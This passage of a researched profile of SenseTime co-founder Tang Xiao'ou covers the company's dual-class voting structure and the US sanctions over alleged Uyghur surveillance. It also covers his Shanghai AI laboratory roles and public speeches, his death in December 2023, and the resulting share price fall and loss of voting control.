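| Everyone else | 68.33% | 22.51% |

On five reserved matters, every share had one vote:

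- changing the company's constitution
- changing the rights of a class of shares
- appointing or removing an independent director
- appointing or removing the auditor
- voluntarily winding up the company.

In these cases Tang had only 26.43% of the votes, so the other shareholders could outvote him. The partnerships mattered more, since they supplied more than a fifth of his votes.

Electing the other directors was not a reserved matter, so Tang alone had enough votes to decide whether Xu Li, who managed the company, stayed on the board. SenseTime said the structure let it benefit from its leaders' "continuing vision and leadership", and warned investors that those leaders' interests might differ from their own.

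### The 2019 trade blacklist

On 9 October 2019 the US government added SenseTime to the Entity List, a trade blacklist run by the Department of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, and eight technology companies. The Bureau accused all 28 of involvement in human rights abuses during a campaign of repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

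The legal test was reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the accusation. But the Bureau didn't publish those facts for SenseTime or describe any SenseTime product, contract or customer in Xinjiang in its explanation, so the notice alone is weak public evidence.

The measure required anyone sending SenseTime goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to get a licence, which officials would by default refuse for most items. It did not stop Americans from investing in the company.

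SenseTime denied the accusation and said its technology had never been used for unethical purposes. The accusation still hurt Tang's side of the business when MIT began reviewing a partnership with SenseTime that funded 27 projects. Wang called the review "disappointing".

SenseTime's former investments are more concrete evidence of a link to Xinjiang. According to the South China Morning Post, it had owned 49% of SenseNets, which helped track the movements of more than 2.5 million people there. The newspaper also mentions a 51% stake in Leon Technology, a surveillance supplier, though this was probably a stake in a joint venture that SenseTime and Leon had set up in 2017. SenseTime sold its SenseNets stake, and it had sold the joint venture stake by April 2019, before the blacklisting. These holdings tie SenseTime to companies in the surveillance business, but they don't establish what its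 own software did in Xinjiang. The newspaper also doesn't say whether SenseNets was tracking people there while SenseTime was a shareholder.

### The Treasury listing and the delayed share sale

SenseTime issued its prospectus on 7 December 2021 and planned to start trading on 17 December. On 10 December, the US Treasury put its Hong Kong subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, on a list of "Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies". Americans may not buy or sell these companies' publicly traded securities.

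This time the government offered some evidence. The U.S. Department of the Treasury said in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* that another subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, had developed programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It said the subsidiary had highlighted in patent applications its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

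If that description is accurate, the applications are strong evidence that the subsidiary had worked on recognising Uyghurs and saw this as a selling point, but not that police used the programs. The Treasury also described a police system in Xinjiang that holds biometric records of millions of Uyghurs and helps flag people as possible threats, but it didn't accuse SenseTime of supplying it. The legal ground for the listing was that SenseTime owned a company that had operated in China's surveillance technology sector, which was a broader test and easier to meet.

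Press reports were sometimes imprecise on these points. *US hits Chinese, North Korean firms with sanctions* says the Treasury accused SenseTime of designing its programs partly for use in Xinjiang, which goes further than the Treasury's own wording. The Standard applies the "military-industrial complex" label to the 2019 blacklisting, although it belongs to the 2021 measure.

SenseTime rejected the allegations and said it was caught in a geopolitical dispute. It added in its *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021) that its products were for civilian and commercial uses and not for any military application. The denial of military use addresses the name of the list better than the accusation, because police surveillance is also a civilian use.

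The company's stronger argument was that the ban did not cover the shares it was selling. Its lawyers gave the opinion in SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021) that the Treasury had named only the Hong Kong subsidiary, which had no publicly traded shares. Investors would be buying shares in the Cayman Islands parent, which was not on the list. SenseTime nevertheless excluded American investors from the sale because the US rules were still changing.

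Tang does not appear to have commented publicly on either measure. When Wang answered the South China Morning Post's questions about the first, Tang and Xu Li were unavailable for interview. As a director, Tang shared formal responsibility for the accuracy of the supplemental prospectus, including its statement about civilian uses. But that statement was the company's, and it is poor evidence of what he personally thought or knew about Xinjiang.

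SenseTime postponed the share sale on 13 December and reopened it a week later. Two banks left the group handling the sale. Some of the large investors who had promised to buy shares dropped out, and others joined. The final group committed about US$512 million, enough for roughly two-thirds of the shares on offer. Trading began on 30 December 2021, 13 days later than planned.

The share sale was much smaller than the US$2 billion estimate the South China Morning Post had reported earlier in the year. SenseTime offered 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, for a total of US$740 million to US$767 million. Even the lowest price valued the company at about US$16.4 billion, a quarter more than in its last private funding round.

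## What was he doing in his last years, and what happened after his death?

Alongside his work at CUHK and SenseTime, Tang held posts at research institutes and on boards in mainland China, Hong Kong and Malaysia.

| Body | What it is | Tang's role |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology | Research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Associate director from January 2009 |
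| HKAI Lab | Hong Kong programme for AI start-ups | Role and dates unconfirmed |
| Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks | Public corporation that runs the city's science parks | Board member, dates unconfirmed |
| Khazanah Nasional | Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund | Board member, dates unconfirmed |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center | Research body in Shanghai | Head from August 2020 |
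| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public research institute | Director when he died |
| Pujiang Lab | Research laboratory in Shanghai | Director when he died |

He still held the Shenzhen post after founding SenseTime. His speaker biography in CUHK's *Living with AI for a Day* lists it alongside his roles as SenseTime's founder, a general chair of ICCV 2019 and editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. The biographies that give him the editor's title are therefore probably right, and his staff page is out of date.

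His seat at Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks was related to his business interests. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2023* lists the company's Hong Kong head office in the Science Park.

### The Shanghai laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory describes itself as a national-level institute for basic theory and key technologies. The city unveiled it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020, a month before Tang's post at the Innovation Center began. SenseTime's obituary of Tang lists the Laboratory but not the Center, so the two may be one organisation under two names. Pujiang Lab seems to be separate, because SenseTime and CUHK both list it alongside the Laboratory. It is unclear how the two labs divided the work. The Shanghai government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023) credits Tang with helping to found the city's AI laboratories.

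The Laboratory's best-known product under Tang was the Intern (书生) family of AI models. In July 2023 SenseTime, the Laboratory and several universities presented an upgraded version at WAIC, including InternLM, a language model like ChatGPT. City News Service's *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland* (2023) reports that InternLM beat ChatGPT in 35 assessments, but this means little without the total number of assessments. The article also describes InternLM as "processing contexts at a trillion-parameter scale", which confuses parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, with context, the text that a user gives it.

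Tang's own part in these models is unclear, but his position was unusual because he both directed the public laboratory and controlled the company that worked with it. The laboratory and the company remained close after his death. SenseTime's annual report lists the release of two InternLM2 models in February 2024 among the company's own achievements.

In Hong Kong, SenseTime and CUHK set up the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence (CPII) in 2020, with support from the government research programme InnoHK. CPII's *In Honor of the Life and Legacy of Professor Xiaoou Tang (1968-2023)* credits him with shaping SenseTime's projects there on computer vision, city management and health. In 2021 he supported the creation of CUHK's Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Its director is Lin Dahua, who also became a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory in November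 2021. Much the same people therefore worked across the university, the company and the public laboratory.

### What he said about AI

The fullest record of Tang's public views is his speech at the first WAIC, on 17 September 2018. CDA数据分析师's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018) is a Chinese transcript of speeches from the conference, though it misprints his surname as Yang. The speech's title, roughly "great love has no borders", is a pun on AI, because the Chinese word for love is spelled *ai* in the Latin alphabet. Tang explained that he meant the borders between AI and traditional industries and between countries.

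He argued that AI companies should make existing businesses more efficient rather than try to overturn them. He thought this was hard because a company has to learn how businesses in many industries work and grow fast enough to negotiate with large partners. For SenseTime, that meant reaching several thousand employees in a short time.

In his demonstration, he showed about ten techniques running on a Chinese television drama, including programs that recognised faces, estimated ages, located 240 points on a face and worked out how the characters were related. He said one use for these techniques was placing advertisements, and then showed a film scene into which SenseTime had inserted a car.

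Tang made his remarks on original research in a long joke about animals. He said many Chinese companies admired wolves, but he preferred sheep, because nobody comes back to deal with a company that wins every negotiation. Sheep follow the flock, however, which didn't suit SenseTime's emphasis on originality. So he wanted SenseTime to be a black sheep, willing to do something different.

On talent, which he called the core of AI, he described three projects:

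- a high-school AI textbook, which he called the world's first and which nearly 100 Chinese schools were using
- an AI alliance with MIT, which SenseTime had signed that April
- a global alliance of universities, launched the same morning, with 15 universities due to meet in the afternoon.

He ended by saying that the Pacific was big enough for the AI of both China and the United States. Thirteen months later, the US government put SenseTime on its trade blacklist.

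The transcript is incomplete. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) quotes him as saying, "There is no artificial intelligence industry; rather, it's always AI+", meaning AI combined with something else. Yicai Global's *AI Needs Integrating With Traditional Industries, SenseTime Founder Says* (2018) also reports the phrase "AI+", but it doesn't appear in the transcript.

Less is known about his later appearances. In 2019 he moderated a discussion between academics and businesspeople at SenseTime's WAIC forum. The panellists included Eric Grimson of MIT, who had been on his thesis committee 23 years earlier. CUHK (2021) lists him as a speaker at WAIC in July 2021.

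He gave his last WAIC speech on 6 July 2023, five months before his death. He called it "Hello, Shanghai" and mostly presented recent research, according to 环球网's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), a Chinese news report. One project was CityNeRF, a three-dimensional model of a whole city. It builds on neural radiance fields, a technique in which a neural network learns from photographs how a scene looks from any angle.

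Tang also mentioned that his team had just won a best paper award at CVPR. According to the news report, this was the first such award at a leading vision conference for a paper written entirely by Chinese scholars. Taken literally, that can't be right, because He Kaiming, Jian Sun and Tang, who won the same award in 2009, were all Chinese. The claim could hold if it means only scholars at Chinese institutions, since Sun worked for Microsoft.

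He ended his speech by telling his audience that good times hadn't brought them together, but that meeting them had made the times good. CUHK presents this as a remark about his students and colleagues. 环球网 reports that he borrowed it from a film, *老师好* ("Hello, teacher"), and addressed it to Shanghai. He may have meant both, since the speech's title echoes the film's.

A search found no statement by Tang on the risks or ethics of AI. Other speakers discussed the subject on the morning of his 2018 speech. Pony Ma, the head of the internet company Tencent, asked how to prevent AI from harming people, and Robin Li of the search company Baidu called safety and control the highest principle of AI ethics. In the transcript, Tang came closest to the subject when he joked about a picture of a sheep with one eye bigger than the other. He said that AI isn't perfect and that sometimes we make mistakes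 too. His views on the risks and ethics of AI can't be inferred from that remark, and he may have discussed them in the parts of the speech missing from the transcript or in his speeches from 2019 to 2022.

### His death and the fall in the share price

Tang died at 11:45 p.m. on Friday 15 December 2023, aged 55. SenseTime (2023) announced his death the next day and attributed it to "health issues". The company's notice to the stock exchange that Sunday, *Passing of the Controlling Shareholder and Executive Director* (2023), gave no further details. Tang still held his chair at CUHK when he died, although some reports called him a former professor there.

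On Monday 18 December, SenseTime's shares fell by as much as 18.3% and closed 11.1% lower, at HK$1.12 (Zhang, 2023, *SenseTime Sinks After Chinese AI Startup's Co-Founder, Biggest Shareholder Dies*). An analyst quoted in *China 'AI dragon' SenseTime plunges* (Chan and Cheng, 2023) said Tang's sudden death was the direct reason for the fall, and added that the balance of votes among the remaining founders and directors might change.

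Investors were already nervous. The shares had closed at HK$1.26 on the Friday, less than a third of their price at the listing two years earlier. Growth had slowed, and the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. In late November Grizzly Research, which bets on falling share prices, had accused SenseTime of inflating its revenue. SenseTime denied this, and its own board later reviewed the accusations and called them unfounded.

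The shares fell further in the new year, closing as low as HK$0.58 in April 2024. But from 1 to 29 May they never closed below HK$1.31, so they had recovered everything they lost on the Monday after his death. The later swings were much larger than the first drop and probably had more to do with SenseTime's business than with Tang.

### What happened to his votes

Under the Hong Kong exchange's rules, the extra votes on Tang's Class A shares ended when he died, so his heirs could inherit the shares but not the control that had come with them. SenseTime confirmed in *Cessation of the Weighted Voting Rights of the Class A Shares*, issued on 18 December, that each share now had one vote instead of ten.

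The effect was large. Before his death, his Class A shares had 69,061 million of about 101,150 million votes, or 68.3%. Afterwards they had 6,906 million out of 38,995 million, or 17.7%. The table shows the change on ordinary matters, calculated from SenseTime's share counts for December 2023:

| Holder | Share of capital | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang's company, Amind | 20.6% | 68.3% | 17.7% |
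| Xu Li | 2.5% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| Wang Xiaogang | 1.6% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Xu Bing | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Everyone else | 74.2% | 24.5% | 63.6% |

The three surviving founders with Class A shares more than doubled their share of the votes, because the total number of votes had shrunk by 61%. Together they had slightly more votes than Amind, but nobody had a majority. Amind and the three founders together had only 36.35% of the votes, so the other shareholders could now outvote them on the election of directors, which Tang had been able to decide alone.

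Two figures in the reports happen to round to 20.6%. One is Tang's stake of 6,906 million shares out of 33,469 million. The other, given as 20.60% in SenseTime's notice, is the combined voting power that Amind and the three founders would have through Class B shares once his shares had changed class.

Neither includes the partnerships through which Tang had controlled another 5.68% of the company at its listing. He had probably given up control of them by 30 November 2022, when the founders promised not to sell any shares that they or their companies held. The total in that promise is too small to include the partnerships' shares.

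The promise ran for two years from 30 December 2022, and SenseTime said it would continue to cover Amind's shares. Whoever inherited Amind therefore couldn't sell those shares until the end of 2024. They were worth about HK$7.7 billion at the price on 18 December 2023. It is unconfirmed who inherited Amind.

SenseTime expected to convert Tang's Class A shares into ordinary Class B shares, one for one. On 29 May 2024, more than five months after his death, the company still had 7,520 million Class A shares, the same number as before. The delay did not affect voting, because the extra votes on his shares had already ended.

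### His successors

Tang's death left seven directors on SenseTime's board. Xu Li, Wang and Xu Bing continued to run the company. SenseTime said it expected no serious effect on daily management, which was believable because Xu Li had run daily operations all along.

SenseTime didn't name a replacement for Tang, but in May 2024 the board proposed Lin as a fourth executive director, which would restore the board to its former size. Shareholders were to vote on 26 June. The result of the vote and the name of Tang's successor at the Shanghai laboratories are unconfirmed.

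SenseTime's *Proposed Appointment of Executive Director and Re-election of the Retiring Directors* (2024) also calls Lin a co-founder and dates his role from November 2014, although the company left him out of its list of co-founders in 2021. CUHK's account of the founding, which includes Tang, Wang and Lin, therefore has more support than the 2021 list suggests. The same document describes Lin as chief scientist for AI infrastructure and large models "since November 2014", but that is surely his present title attached to the date he joined.

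Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, praised Tang in May 2024 as one of the first people in the city to turn research into a business. Rocky Tuan, the head of CUHK, who had visited Tang at SenseTime in Shanghai in September 2023, described his death as sudden. CUHK also recalled that Tang was credited with making the university the "Whampoa Military Academy" of Chinese computer vision, a nickname that refers to the school founded in 1924 to train officers for China's revolutionary army.

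SenseTime was already moving away from the work it was known for. In 2023 its revenue fell by 10.6% to 3.4 billion yuan, and it lost 6.5 billion yuan. Sales of generative AI, which produces text and images, tripled to 1.2 billion yuan, or 35% of revenue. City management software fell from about 30% of revenue a year earlier to less than 10%.
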